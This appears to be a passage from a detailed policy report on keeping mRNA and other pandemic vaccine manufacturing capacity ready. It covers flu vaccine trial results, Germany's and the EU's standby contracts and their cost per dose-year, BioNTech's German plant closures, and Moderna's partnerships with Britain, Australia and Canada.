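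mFlusiva's advantage was larger for serious illness. Only 22 people in the mRNA group needed hospital, emergency or urgent care for flu, compared with 42 in the other group, a reduction of 48 per cent. With so few cases, the true reduction could be as low as 13 per cent or as high as 69. The vaccine also did better against H3N2, a flu subtype in which nearly half of the circulating viruses did not match the vaccine. The advantage was 22 per cent against all H3N2 viruses and 31 per cent against those that matched. That is evidence against the idea that mRNA fails as soon as a virus changes, although the margin did narrow.

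In June the FDA (2026) described gaps in the evidence to its advisers. The trial covered a single season and excluded people with weakened immune systems. Participants were healthier than the people who would get the vaccine in practice, and the vaccine's advantage was smaller in those with high-risk conditions (22 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the rest). For people over 65, Moderna relied on a separate study of about 3,000 people in which mFlusiva raised more antibodies than a high-dose vaccine. The laboratory test used viruses matched to Moderna's strains, which may have favoured mFlusiva. The FDA therefore gave full approval for ages 50 to 64 and, for those 65 and over, accelerated approval that depends on a further trial.

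In pooled safety data from nearly 72,000 people over 50, half of whom had received the mRNA vaccine, nobody developed myocarditis or pericarditis within 42 days. This is reassuring only for older adults, because men under 30 are most at risk. Deaths were almost equal in the two groups, 102 and 97. There were more deaths of unspecified cause after the mRNA vaccine, 23 against 9, but few occurred within a month of the injection, and the FDA judged that the vaccine was unlikely to be responsible.

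The trial did not test speed, which is the main reason to hold mRNA in reserve. Flu strains are chosen months before each season, so an mRNA maker on the ordinary calendar gains nothing from being able to start later.

### A vaccine against H5 bird flu

The mFlusiva result also matters for Moderna's vaccine against H5 bird flu, mRNA-1018, which CEPI has supported since December 2025. Moderna says it plans to enrol about 4,000 adults in the United States and Britain in the vaccine's late-stage trial. The trial measures safety and immune response rather than protection, because H5 is not spreading between people. The United States had recorded 71 human infections and two deaths since 2024, most of them linked to contact with livestock, according to pharmaphorum's *CEPI steps in to fund Moderna's pandemic flu jab*.

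Moderna plans to support its application with the seasonal flu vaccine trial. Both vaccines instruct cells to make the same kind of flu surface protein, so if one protects people, the other is more likely to. But nobody has established what antibody level protects people after an mRNA flu vaccine, and most people have had seasonal flu while almost nobody has had H5. With an approval, regulators would therefore have a known dose, safety data and an inspected manufacturing process, but the degree of protection would remain uncertain until a pandemic began.

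CEPI's contribution of up to $54.3 million is about 7 per cent of the cancelled American award, though that award covered more than one trial. In return, Moderna has agreed to reserve 20 per cent of its H5 vaccine capacity in a pandemic for poorer countries, at affordable prices. The agreement gives the US government no comparable claim.

### How the alternatives compare

| Technology | From sequence to first human trial, 2020 | Scale | Storage | Record |
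|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | About 2 months | Small plants; about 3.4 billion doses in 2021 from two makers | Freezer, then weeks in a refrigerator | About 95% efficacy for two COVID-19 vaccines, 48% for CureVac's |
| Viral vector (a harmless carrier virus) | About 2 months | Large cell-culture tanks; over 2 billion AstraZeneca doses in 2021 | Refrigerator for most; freezer for some | Worked against COVID-19 and Ebola; rare blood clots after two COVID-19 vaccines |
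| Killed whole virus | About 3 months | Must grow the pathogen itself; billions of Chinese COVID-19 doses in 2021 | Refrigerator | Long success against polio and rabies; about 51% for Sinovac's COVID-19 vaccine in Brazil |
| Protein | About 4½ months | Cell cultures; yield differs with each protein | Refrigerator | Hepatitis B, shingles and flu; about 90% for Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which arrived late |
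| Antibodies | About 5 months | Hundreds of milligrams per person | Refrigerator | In use against COVID-19 before any vaccine in the US; later variants escaped most of them |

The times in the table are for the first company to reach human trials with each technology, and for vector and protein vaccines they are shorter than the National Academies' figures. The efficacy figures come from different trials against different variants, so small differences mean little. Whole-virus vaccines are not inherently slow, since Chinese companies had them in human trials within about three months and made billions of doses. But those companies had to grow a dangerous virus in high-security plants, which mRNA manufacturing does not require, and a virus that grew poorly would have stopped them.

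An injection of ready-made antibodies protects within hours or days, while a vaccine needs weeks to produce immunity. Antibodies can also help people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccination. But protecting 330 million people at 300 milligrams each would take 99 tonnes of antibody, compared with about 20 kilograms of mRNA for two vaccine doses each. Antibodies therefore make sense for health workers and the most vulnerable in the first months, but not for a whole population.

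Developers are trying to remove the weaknesses of the other technologies. CEPI will give POP Biotechnologies up to $9.7 million more for a system that attaches proteins to nanoparticles, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*. The company hopes to use the system quickly against unknown diseases, and the first target is H5N1. In Mexico, Avi-Mex makes Patria, a vector vaccine based on Newcastle disease virus, which infects birds. Regulators have authorised the injected form, and a nasal form is in early trials, according to Bastian (2026), *New NextGen Covid Vaccine Trials in Europe and the US*. The bird virus grows in eggs, so existing flu vaccine factories could make Patria.

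### Where mRNA may fail

The clearest weakness of mRNA vaccines is against bacteria. Many of the best bacterial vaccines, including those against pneumococcus and meningococcus, teach the immune system to recognise the sugar coat around the cell, but mRNA carries instructions only for proteins. Human cells may also fold a bacterial protein differently or attach sugars of their own, and the immune system would then learn to recognise the wrong shape. Bacteria also have thousands of proteins, which makes it harder to choose a target.

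Some bacterial diseases are easier to target with mRNA vaccines. Tetanus and diphtheria each cause symptoms through a single protein toxin, and mRNA could in principle encode a harmless version of either toxin. Moderna has tested mRNA vaccines against Lyme disease in people. Antibiotics work against most bacteria, so a reserve useful only against viruses would leave a smaller gap than it might seem, except where a bacterium resists the available drugs.

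mRNA does not solve every viral problem either. In 2025 Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, which can harm unborn babies, failed to prevent infection in a large trial. Developers have tried several technologies against HIV for decades without a licensed vaccine. In such cases the trouble is that nobody knows which immune response protects people, and a faster factory does not help.

### Reserving more than one technology

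The European Union's standby contracts cover mRNA, viral-vector and protein vaccines. The argument for this mix is that different technologies fail for different reasons. However, some failures are common to all of them. For example, if developers choose the wrong part of the virus as a target, every vaccine that uses it will fail.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the target is wrong and, if it is right, each technology has a four-in-five chance of producing a good vaccine. A reserve with one technology would succeed 64 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for two technologies and 79 per cent for three. These numbers are invented, but whenever technologies share a common cause of failure, each added one raises the chance of success by less than the one before, while another idle plant costs about the same.

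Supporting two mRNA developers is valuable and cheap insurance for a government, because one developer's vaccine can fail while another's succeeds, and one plant could make either. CureVac's vaccine failed while two others with the same basic technology succeeded. Protein vaccines are a sensible second technology because they keep in a refrigerator, have a long safety record, and give people who refuse mRNA an alternative. They are slower to start, but this matters less in a backup, provided that work on them begins at the same time as on the mRNA vaccine. Viral vectors have done better in recent emergencies, but idle capacity for them is expensive.

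Putting several technologies in one building would save money but risk the kind of cross-contamination that happened at Emergent's plant. Separate sites, each with its own routine work, would cost more, but a fault at one would not stop the others.

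## What do governments pay for standby capacity, and what have they got for it?

Germany and the European Union both pay manufacturers to keep vaccine capacity free, and both have spread the contracts across several companies and technologies. Their published figures are enough to work out a price. Neither scheme is known to have delivered a dose in an emergency, so the best evidence of what the money has bought is which contractors and plants remain.

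### The German contracts

In March 2022 the German cabinet approved spending of up to €2.861 billion through 2029 on contracts with five bidders: BioNTech, CureVac with GSK, the chemicals group Wacker with the drug manufacturer CordenPharma, and the contract manufacturers Celonic and IDT Biologika. The economy ministry wanted an annual standby fee to preserve the capacity companies had built up during the COVID-19 pandemic, Dawn reported. ZEPAI, a new government centre within the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, signed the contracts on 3 May, according to the institute's *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts Signed for Rapid Availability of Vaccines* (2022). The institute also tests and releases vaccines in Germany.

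The German government set out the main terms of its standby contracts in a reply to members of parliament (Bundesregierung, *Aufgaben des neu errichteten Zentrums für Pandemie-Impfstoffe und Therapeutika*, 2022). Each contractor must hold capacity for at least 80 million doses a year and carry out the core production steps in its own plants in Germany. It must also secure critical supplies from within the EU or from its own stock. Deliveries must normally start in the fourth month after a first order. The government can choose a vaccine against any pathogen, including a vaccine still in trials. Its first order must be for at least 40 million doses, and it can order no more than 400 million a year from one contractor.

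Each contract starts with a set-up phase of up to two years, during which the company earns no fee and has to show that it is ready. A five-year standby phase follows, during which the government pays a yearly fee. In a pandemic, the government stops paying the fee and pays for doses instead, at prices the two sides would negotiate then, according to a 2024 report by the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 15 (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit)*. If the chosen vaccine is not authorised within a year of the first order, production stops and the contract returns to standby.

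At the contractual minimum, one company makes about 6.7 million doses a month, so the smallest permitted order would take six months to deliver, and the last dose would arrive nine months after the order. All five contractors together could have supplied two doses for each of Germany's 84 million people in about five months of deliveries. A plant as large as BioNTech's in Marburg could make doses much faster than the minimum rate. If the government ordered at the start of an efficacy trial as long as Moderna's in 2020, the first doses would be ready at about the time of the result. If it ordered only after authorisation, people would wait another three months for them.

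### Three contracts out of five

By May 2024 the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *ZEPAI FAQ* listed only BioNTech, IDT and the Wacker–CordenPharma partnership as contractors. Together they held capacity for 160 million mRNA doses and 80 million viral-vector doses a year. The contract with CureVac and GSK and the one with Celonic had ended. This was at least half a year before BioNTech took over CureVac in 2025, so the takeover did not cause it. The audit office reports that both contracts ended early, in the set-up phase, but gives no reason.

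BARDA spent about $400 million building and equipping its three American sites before it knew whether they could do the job. Germany did not pay its contractors during the set-up phase, so it owed nothing for the two that dropped out, but it lost 160 million of its planned 400 million doses a year. It also seems to have lost protein vaccines, which the government counted among those the contracts covered in 2022. By 2024 only mRNA and vector vaccines remained.

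The first five-year terms of the surviving contracts probably end between late 2028 and about spring 2029. The five years count from the start of standby, and the set-up phase could last two years at most, so the last contractor had to be ready by about spring 2024. Germany spent only €15.8 million on the contracts in 2023, roughly seven weeks of the average fee for one contract, which suggests the earliest standby phase began late that year.

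BioNTech's contract is the one whose standby phase has an uncertain start date. BioNTech (2022) announced an initial term of five years and said the contract would secure supply against potential threats "by 2027", which would fit a standby phase that began at once. But the government had budgeted nothing for fees in 2022, and it could hardly have spent so little in 2023 if BioNTech had been on standby all year.

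| Contractor | Vaccine type | Status in August 2026 | End of first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNTech | mRNA | In force, but its main German plants are to close | Probably late 2028 to spring 2029; spring 2027 if the term began with the award |
| Wacker and CordenPharma | mRNA | In force | 2029 |
| IDT Biologika | Viral vector | In force | Late 2028 to spring 2029 |
| CureVac and GSK | mRNA | Ended by May 2024 | Never reached standby |
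| Celonic | Vector or protein | Ended by May 2024 | Never reached standby |

The three remaining contracts cost far less than the original ceiling. For 2025 the health ministry cut its planned spending from €604.6 million to €336.1 million because two contracts had ended. The draft 2026 budget kept the same amount, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 15 (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit)* (2025). This annual sum is about €4 per German and close to what Slaoui thought a single dedicated American plant would cost. The ministry spent €15.8 million in 2023 and budgeted €486.1 million for 2024. If spending matches these budgets, the total by the end of 2026 will be about €1.17 billion.

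### What the auditors have found

The audit office's published criticism concerns ZEPAI, the centre that manages the standby contracts, not the plants. In September 2024 all eight of ZEPAI's permanent posts were empty. Since late 2021 it had relied almost entirely on temporary staff, with more than 70 fixed-term employment contracts, none running beyond the end of 2025. The auditors called this unsustainable. They also thought ZEPAI's budget was too large, because it still assumed five standby contracts and included research that the centre was not doing.

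ZEPAI needs staff who know the plants well, because it has to judge whether each plant is ready. Its auditors check the raw materials, production lines and personnel that each company promised in its preparedness plan, and a company cannot enter the paid phase without their approval. This arrangement is better than the one at Emergent, where the official responsible for BARDA said nobody had told him of the inspectors' findings.

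In 2024 the audit office was also examining the contracts. Oliver Sievers, who runs the relevant division, told a parliamentary inquiry in December 2025 that an audit of vaccine procurement was still under way and that he could not comment on it (Bundestag, *Protokoll der 12. Sitzung*, 2025). He did not name the standby contracts, on which Germany had by then been paying fees for about two years.

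The office has been much harsher about the ministry's purchase of face masks, an example of how much it can cost to buy stock instead. The ministry bought 5.8 billion masks in the pandemic for €5.9 billion, distributed 1.7 billion of them in Germany, and has since destroyed more than half of the total. Managing the surplus had cost €517 million by the end of 2024, about as much as a year and a half of fees for the three standby contracts. The ministry denies that it bought too many, given what it knew in 2020.

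### BioNTech leaves its German plants

On 5 May 2026 BioNTech announced that it would give up its sites in Marburg, Idar-Oberstein and Singapore, along with CureVac's former headquarters in Tübingen. Up to 1,860 people would lose their jobs, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech to slash 1,860 jobs, exit sites in Germany and Singapore*. The company had lost €531.9 million in the first quarter as sales of its COVID-19 vaccine fell, and it wanted to spend its money on cancer drugs. It expected the four sites to be underused or idle within two years, partly because of the "completion of contracts". It said the closures would not affect its contractual obligations.

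The standby fee did not cover Marburg's costs and was too small to change this decision. The three German contracts cost an average of €112 million a year each, while BioNTech expects to save about €500 million a year by 2029 by shrinking its network. A company also does not need Marburg to hold the reserved capacity. Eighty million doses a year is ten batches of the size BioNTech produced there in 2021, and less than 3 per cent of the three billion doses it says the plant can make.

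On 28 September, ntv's *Biontech macht drei Standorte mit 1800 Mitarbeitern dicht* (2026) reported that no buyer had come forward for the three German sites. Tübingen will close at the end of 2027, Marburg in early 2028 and Idar-Oberstein at the end of 2028, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Drei deutsche Biontech-Standorte schließen*.

Berlin first responded the day after the May announcement, when a government spokesperson said that other companies could offset the loss of BioNTech's production (Seythal, 2026, *Germany says vaccine supply secure despite BioNTech production loss*, Reuters). This is plausible for routine COVID-19 vaccine, since BioNTech plans to make its last batches in Germany in 2026 and hand all later production to Pfizer (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *BioNTech Factory Closures Spark Concerns Over EU Supplies Amid Trade Tensions*). Sebastian Dullien, an economist quoted in the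 same article, was less confident about supply in a crisis. He pointed out that vaccine ran short in the COVID-19 pandemic partly because companies chose production sites on business grounds alone. He wanted the government to take stock of the remaining capacity and support European plants with subsidies or purchasing rules.

In August opposition members of parliament asked about the standby contracts. The government's answer, *Wirtschaftliches Potenzial der Biotechnologie und aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der BioNTech SE* (Bundesregierung, 2026), came three months after the closures became public. The government pointed to the two other contractors and the EU's scheme, and said the contractual consequences would need examining if the closures stopped BioNTech from meeting its obligations.

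The two other German contractors cannot fully replace BioNTech. IDT's reservation is for vector vaccines. Wacker and CordenPharma have agreed to 80 million mRNA doses a year, and the government can raise this to 100 million, according to Wacker's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2022). If BioNTech's 80 million doses were lost, Germany would have 80 to 100 million mRNA doses a year under contract instead of 160 million. It could order more, up to the limit of 400 million per contractor, but no company has promised to have that capacity free.

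BioNTech might keep its promise by using another plant, but the 2022 contract terms require the core steps to take place in the contractor's own plants in Germany, and Pfizer's plants in the EU scheme are in Belgium and Ireland. It is unclear whether BioNTech's remaining German facilities could make 80 million doses a year. This matters less if the contract ends in 2027, before Marburg closes. If the contract runs until late 2028 or 2029, as the spending figures suggest, Marburg would close several months to a year or more before it ends.

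Owning shares in a manufacturer has not helped either. The German state put €300 million into CureVac in 2020 and still held 13.3 per cent when BioNTech offered to buy the company. It exchanged those shares and now owns 0.6 per cent of BioNTech, with no right to a seat on the supervisory board. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Moderna had been considering buying the plants, but the government knew of no talks between its members and Moderna or any other possible buyer.

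### EU FAB

The EU's scheme, EU FAB, belongs to HERA, the European Commission's department for health emergency preparedness. In June 2023 the EU agency HaDEA signed a framework contract with four contractors on HERA's behalf, reserving capacity for 325 million doses a year, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). Pfizer's companies in Ireland and Belgium cover mRNA vaccines, and Bilthoven Biologicals in the Netherlands covers vector vaccines. Two Spanish contractors cover protein vaccines: Hipra, and CZ Vaccines together with Reig Jofre.

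The EU's contractors have to keep their plants up to date and their staff trained, monitor their suppliers, and keep stockpiles where necessary. The crisis phase starts only after the authorities have recognised a public health emergency and the Commission has decided to buy vaccine, whereas Germany's government can place an order at any time. The EU also leaves delivery deadlines to the purchase contracts, while the German contracts set the deadline in advance, at the fourth month.

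EU publications are inconsistent about the cost. In April 2022, HaDEA's *EU4Health call to guarantee a fast response to future health emergencies* (2022) invited bids with "a yearly budget of €160 million", but the European Commission's factsheet for the same call, *EU FAB* (2022), lists €160 million as the "overall budget".

The €160 million is more likely to be a yearly sum than a four-year total. It came from HERA's one-year work plan for 2022, and "overall" may mean all three vaccine types together. If it had to last four years, the EU would be paying 12 cents per dose-year, less than a tenth of the German price, which seems low for companies that must keep trained staff and stocks of materials. Either way, the figure is a budget that the Commission set before it saw any bids. None of these publications gives the sum it has paid since.

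The German government's answer of August 2026 still describes the 325 million doses as reserved, so the scheme was in force three years after signing. The answer gives no end date, and there is no sign that the scheme has been renewed, tested in a full-scale exercise or activated.

For Germany, EU FAB is a weaker backup than it looks. Its 325 million doses are fewer than one for each of the EU's 450 million people, and Germany's share by population would be about 60 million. Only some of those would be mRNA, and all of the mRNA would come from Pfizer, which is also taking over BioNTech's routine production. If BioNTech also relied on Pfizer to meet its German obligation, two standby schemes and the routine market would depend on the same company.

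### The price of a dose-year

Germany's spending ceiling of €2.86 billion for capacity of 400 million doses a year over five years works out to €1.43 per dose of capacity per year. The three remaining contracts cost almost the same per dose. The two that ended would have cost more, about €1.68, since their loss cut the 2025 budget by €268.5 million for 160 million doses of annual capacity.

| Scheme | Fee per year | Doses reserved per year | Price per dose-year |
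|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, five contracts at the 2022 ceiling | €572 million | 400 million | €1.43 |
| Germany, the three remaining contracts | €336 million | 240 million | €1.40 |
| Germany, the two contracts that ended | €269 million | 160 million | €1.68 |
| EU FAB, if the budget is yearly | €160 million | 325 million | €0.49 |
| EU FAB, if the budget covers four years | €40 million | 325 million | €0.12 |

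Germany pays nearly three times as much as the EU, most likely because it asked for plants on its own territory and a fixed delivery date. Wacker also had to create new capacity in Halle during the unpaid set-up phase, and presumably expected the later fees to cover some of the cost. EU FAB buys priority at existing manufacturers, some of which, like Pfizer, would be running their plants anyway.

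Both prices are far above the 3 cents per dose-year that Kis and Rizvi's figures imply for an idle mRNA line. Much of the difference comes from scale, because their line can make nearly a billion 30-microgram doses a year, while Germany reserves 80 million from each company. Keeping such a line staffed and its workers in practice would cost about $50 million a year, or some 60 cents per dose-year if the buyer reserves only 80 million doses. The rest of the German price has to cover filling lines, stocks of materials and profit, and in IDT's case more expensive vector capacity. Germany could get many more doses for the same money by reserving whole lines from one or two companies, but it would then lose more of its capacity if one of them left.

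The prices per dose-year also leave out several costs that the buyer will pay later. The largest is the vaccine itself, for which Germany has not agreed a price. At the €12 a dose that the EU agreed to pay for Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine in 2020, the minimum first order of 40 million doses would cost €480 million, more than a year of fees for all three contracts. Trials will cost extra. Running ZEPAI, which has a budget of €13.8 million a year, adds about 6 cents per dose-year.

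Nominal capacity may also overstate what the plants would produce. If German capacity were discounted by the 40 to 60 per cent that Shafira and McDonnell found typical, the price would rise to between €2.33 and €3.50. Regular audits should make a contracted figure more reliable than a manufacturer's own estimate, so the true price is probably nearer the lower end of that range or below it. Dose size is a separate risk, because the government's summary of the terms gives the number of doses but not how much RNA each one must contain.

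### Britain's unfinished plant

Britain paid to build a facility instead of reserving manufacturing capacity. In 2018 the government committed £66 million to the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre at Harwell, near Oxford, a non-profit company founded by the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The centre was supposed to develop vaccines in normal times and produce them in an emergency. In May 2020 ministers added £93 million so that it could open in 2021, a year early, with enough capacity to supply the whole population within six months. Another £38 million went to a temporary facility that would be ready sooner.

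The building was not ready in time for the pandemic. Some of the equipment meant for the centre went to Oxford Biomedica, a nearby company that already had trained staff, and it used the equipment to make AstraZeneca's vaccine. In April 2022, the month Germany awarded its contracts, the centre sold the unfinished site to Catalent, an American contract manufacturer. Catalent said it would spend up to £120 million to complete it.

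The centre never made a dose at Harwell. The investment produced vaccine only through equipment that went into a working plant, which is more evidence for warm plants over new buildings. The government had paid for construction but expected the centre to cover its own costs once it opened, and sold it before that could be tested. Later in 2022 Britain signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which has built its own plant on the same campus.

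### Which contract terms keep capacity alive

A reservation contract lasts only as long as the owner wants to keep the plant, unless the contract makes leaving expensive. The German terms specify where production must take place, but in August 2026 the government could not say what would happen if BioNTech broke them. A stronger contract would set a penalty in advance, such as repaying past fees, and would give the government or another contractor the right to take over the equipment.

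It would also require long notice. BioNTech gave about 20 months' notice that production at Marburg is due to stop. Germany allowed its contractors up to two years to get ready, so a replacement chosen on the day of the announcement might not be ready in time.

The fee also has to be large enough to affect whether the owner keeps the plant open. Reserving a little capacity at each of several companies protects against one vaccine failing, but a reservation of ten batches a year won't keep a large factory open. To keep a particular plant open, a government has to pay for a whole production line there or bring it enough routine orders. If it only wants priority, it can pay much less, as the EU probably does, and accept that the plant may close.

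Contracts with manufacturers that have no vaccine of their own also need a guarantee that the vaccine's developer will share its process. Wacker and CordenPharma can make other companies' mRNA vaccines, so Germany avoids depending on a single developer that might fail. Together they also cover most of the supply chain. Wacker makes the DNA template and the mRNA, which it encloses in nanoparticles, while CordenPharma makes the lipids, including custom ones, and fills the vials. But the government plans to approach the vaccine's developer only once the need arises. The developer would then have to hand over its process in the middle of an emergency, and might prefer to use its own plants. Germany could ask developers to agree now, as a condition of funding or buying their vaccines.

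The initial terms of the remaining German contracts will probably run out between late 2028 and 2029. The government can extend each contract by a year, up to three times, but only if the company agrees.

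## Can routine vaccines keep the plants busy, in richer and poorer countries?

BioNTech decided to leave Marburg even though it was earning a standby fee, because the fee was small compared with the cost of an underused plant. The alternative is to give a plant enough ordinary work to cover its costs, such as making flu or COVID-19 vaccine in normal years, with the government getting priority use of its production lines in an emergency. Regular work also prevents most of the decay described earlier.

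The arrangement depends on sales of routine products, and demand for the main one has collapsed. If demand is strong, however, an emergency order displaces vaccines that people need every year. Some products also keep staff busy on equipment too small to be much use in a pandemic.

### How much work a plant needs

By Kis and Rizvi's figures, a 30-litre line has fixed costs, including staff and building, of less than about $32 million a year. If the manufacturer clears $5 on each routine dose after paying for ingredients, filling and delivery, it can cover those costs by selling about 6.5 million doses a year. If it clears 50 cents, it has to sell 64 million. Prices in rich countries make the smaller number realistic, while manufacturers selling to poor countries usually need to sell closer to the larger one.

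Keeping a production line busy is much harder than paying for it. Moderna's flu vaccine, mFlusiva, contains 37.5 micrograms of RNA per dose, so one modelled line could make about 880 million doses a year. Americans use roughly 150 million flu shots of all kinds each season. If a third of those were mRNA, which would be a great success for a vaccine approved only for people aged 50 and over, one line could make them in 25 batches, or about three weeks.

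COVID-19 vaccine would take up even less plant time. American retail outlets had given 13.2 million COVID-19 shots that season by 24 October 2025, about 30 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Webull's *Moderna (MRNA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Nine batches would have supplied them all at 50 micrograms per shot, the dose in Moderna's original booster.

A plant can stay ready without running at full capacity, though. The earlier estimate of readiness costs assumed one practice batch a month, so 25 batches of flu vaccine would be enough for two lines. The small doses that make mRNA attractive in an emergency also mean that routine demand can give only a few plants enough practice, however popular the vaccines become.

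Because the lines are little used, displacing routine vaccines is also less of a worry than at a busy conventional plant. Flu almost vanished in the winter of 2020–21, when people were avoiding each other, so missing a season of flu vaccine might do little harm in a pandemic with similar restrictions. The timing of an emergency order would matter more. Moderna's revenue was $145 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Moderna reports stronger outlook as pipeline advances and losses narrow*, and $1.3 billion in the third, when pharmacies stock up for autumn (Moderna (2026)). An order in July would compete with the year's main production run, while one in January would probably come when the lines were quiet.

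### Moderna's agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada

Moderna has gone furthest with this model. It has signed partnerships with three governments, each of which supports a local plant by committing to buy Moderna's respiratory vaccines for years. In return, Moderna promises them priority and much higher output in a pandemic.

The British plant is at Harwell, on the same campus as the centre that the government sold unfinished in 2022. Ministers opened it on 24 September 2025, and Moderna is to invest more than £1 billion in British research over the ten-year partnership, according to the UK government's *Millions of vaccines to be made in Oxfordshire*. The plant can make 100 million doses a year and 250 million in a pandemic, according to its site head, Isom (2026), in *Powering mRNA Vaccine Production*. It makes only the bulk vaccine, so other British companies fill the vials.

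The Australian plant, at Clayton in Melbourne, opened in December 2024. Ward's *New vaccine facility a shot in the arm for Australians* reports a capacity of 100 million doses a year and up to 200 million in a pandemic. But *Celebrating the official launch of the Moderna Technology Centre*, from Monash University, which hosts the plant, gives 100 million as the pandemic figure. The lower figure is safer for planning.

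Canada's plant, at Laval in Quebec, can make 30 million doses a year and 100 million in a pandemic. Health Canada licensed it in September 2024, seven months after construction finished, and the first doses followed a year later (Pharmaceutical Technology). A company in Cambridge, Ontario, fills the vials (Government of Canada, 2025). The plant took almost three years from the start of construction to the first doses, with no emergency to speed up the work.

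| Plant | Routine capacity a year | Pandemic capacity a year | Time to make two doses per resident in a pandemic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwell, Britain | 100 million | 250 million | 7 months | Partnership deliveries under way by mid-2026 |
| Clayton, Australia | 100 million | 100 or 200 million | 3 to 7 months | Had its licence by November 2025, with shipments due to grow from late 2025 |
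| Laval, Canada | 30 million | 100 million | 10 months | Delivering since September 2025 |

These times assume full output and exclude trials and testing. If Harwell's output fell 40 to 60 per cent below full capacity, as Shafira and McDonnell found typical, making two doses for everyone in Britain would take 11 to 17 months.

In September 2026 the British regulator approved Moderna's updated COVID-19 vaccine for the coming NHS programme (Everson (2026), in *Moderna’s updated COVID-19 mRNA vaccine approved by MHRA*), so Moderna can sell a current vaccine to its main British customer. But even giving two mRNA vaccines a year to all of Britain's roughly 13 million people aged 65 and over would use only about a quarter of Harwell's routine capacity.

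Britain has not disclosed what it pays Moderna. The Department of Health and Social Care's contract notice, *Pandemic Resilience, Supply & R&D Agreement for mRNA vaccines* (2023), gives the value as £1, a placeholder, because competitors might use the real figure to calculate Moderna's price per dose. The department also awarded the contract without competition, under an exemption for essential security interests. The Australian deal is reportedly worth A$2 billion over ten years, but the premier of Victoria declined to give details. That would be A$1 to A$2 per dose-year of pandemic capacity, between the EU and German prices. If the sum includes the vaccines themselves, the capacity cost less.

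### Routine sales plus a fee

The partnerships also include a standby fee. Moderna's *Net Product Sales*, part of the notes to its 2025 accounts, records $80 million of "stand-ready manufacturing revenue" from governments for maintaining capacity, up from none the year before. Moderna does not name the governments. Subtracting vaccine sales from total revenue leaves $89 million of other income from outside the United States and Europe, and only $3 million from Europe, so most of the fee must have come from outside both regions, almost certainly from Canada and Australia.

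If those two countries paid the whole $80 million, and their plants can make 200 to 300 million doses in a pandemic year, the price was 27 to 40 cents per dose-year. Germany pays about €1.40. This comparison understates the cost of the Moderna deals, because some of it is probably included in the price of the routine vaccine, and the fees may have covered only part of 2025. But it suggests that a plant with routine customers can offer standby capacity for a lower fee than one kept mainly for emergencies.

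The fee did not cover the cost of idle capacity across Moderna. In 2025 the company recorded $93 million in charges for unused capacity and winding plants down, according to Reuters' *Moderna posts FY 2025 net product sales of USD 1.82 billion*. It also wrote off $291 million of inventory, about 16 per cent of its product sales. In the second quarter of 2026 unused capacity cost another $23 million.

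The Tony Blair Institute worries that Britain is coming to depend on one technology at one site. Its *Vaccine Sovereignty as a Strategy for the UK's Future Health* (2026) recommends that the government pay several groups of existing British manufacturers an annual retainer for first rights to their emergency output, and use routine NHS purchases to keep them in business. This seems sensible, but the NHS buys a limited amount of vaccine, and orders that keep a second manufacturer going would leave Harwell with less work.

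### Falling sales and the hope of flu vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine sales fell by about 90 per cent in three years, from a peak of $18.4 billion in 2022 to $6.7 billion in 2023, $3.1 billion in 2024 and $1.8 billion in 2025. Its sales of all vaccines in Europe, where Pfizer and BioNTech held the EU's main contract, fell from $1.35 billion in 2023 to $50 million in 2025, which would have left a plant that depended on European orders with almost nothing to make.

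Long purchase commitments protect a plant from this kind of collapse while they last. If the ten years count from signing, the British and Australian agreements run out in about 2032. The buyers will then be in the same position as Germany when its contracts expire, except that their plants will have had several years of routine production.

Sales have started to recover. Moderna now expects its 2026 revenue to be 15 to 25 per cent higher than in 2025, at about $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion. Flu vaccine is the main hope for later years. In *Moderna builds post-Covid case on flu and cancer vaccines*, the S&P Global analysts Jhawar and Jain (2026) project that sales of mFlusiva, Moderna's flu vaccine, will rise every year until 2033, but they expect a modest contribution at first. Most flu shots will probably still be made in eggs and cells for some years, which will limit how much work flu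 vaccine gives mRNA plants.

### Cancer vaccines

Cancer may become a bigger business for mRNA companies than infectious disease. In August 2026 Merck and Moderna announced that their personalised melanoma vaccine had succeeded in a Phase 3 trial, though they released only headline results. Each batch is made for one patient, based on the mutations in their tumour. Pecci (2026), in *mRNA cancer vaccines’ biggest barriers to market*, quotes Amy Walker, who runs a company that makes DNA for mRNA producers: "How do you scale out versus scale up?" Scaling out means running thousands of small batches side by side, whereas a pandemic calls for a few very large ones.

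The vaccine uses very little RNA. In its earlier trial, patients received up to nine doses of 1 milligram. Treating 10,000 people a year on that schedule would take 90 grams of RNA, little more than one batch from a 30-litre line. If a company switched all of that equipment to a pandemic vaccine at 30 micrograms a dose, it would make about 3 million doses a year and 10,000 cancer patients would lose their treatment, so governments should not count this equipment as surge capacity.

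Cancer vaccines could still preserve some useful skills. A laboratory that releases thousands of batches a year, each with a new sequence, must learn to test them very quickly, because testing takes far longer than making a batch. A small line could also make the first trial doses of a new vaccine, which need only a few grams of RNA. But BioNTech is giving up large German plants to concentrate on cancer drugs, so success with cancer vaccines gives a company no reason to keep big reactors.

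### Singapore's pilot

Singapore wants to keep a small plant running by making flu vaccine. In September 2026 its health minister, Ong Ye Kung, described plans to support an mRNA flu vaccine developed and made there, probably with Hilleman Laboratories, a joint venture between the drug company MSD and the Wellcome Trust. "You need to produce it for peacetime and keep the facility warm," he told Yap (2026), in *New mRNA vaccines to be developed, produced in S’pore*. Ong rated Singapore as 50 per cent prepared for an unknown disease. He hoped Hilleman's current work on a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus would raise that to 60 per cent, and thought making an mRNA flu vaccine would raise it further.

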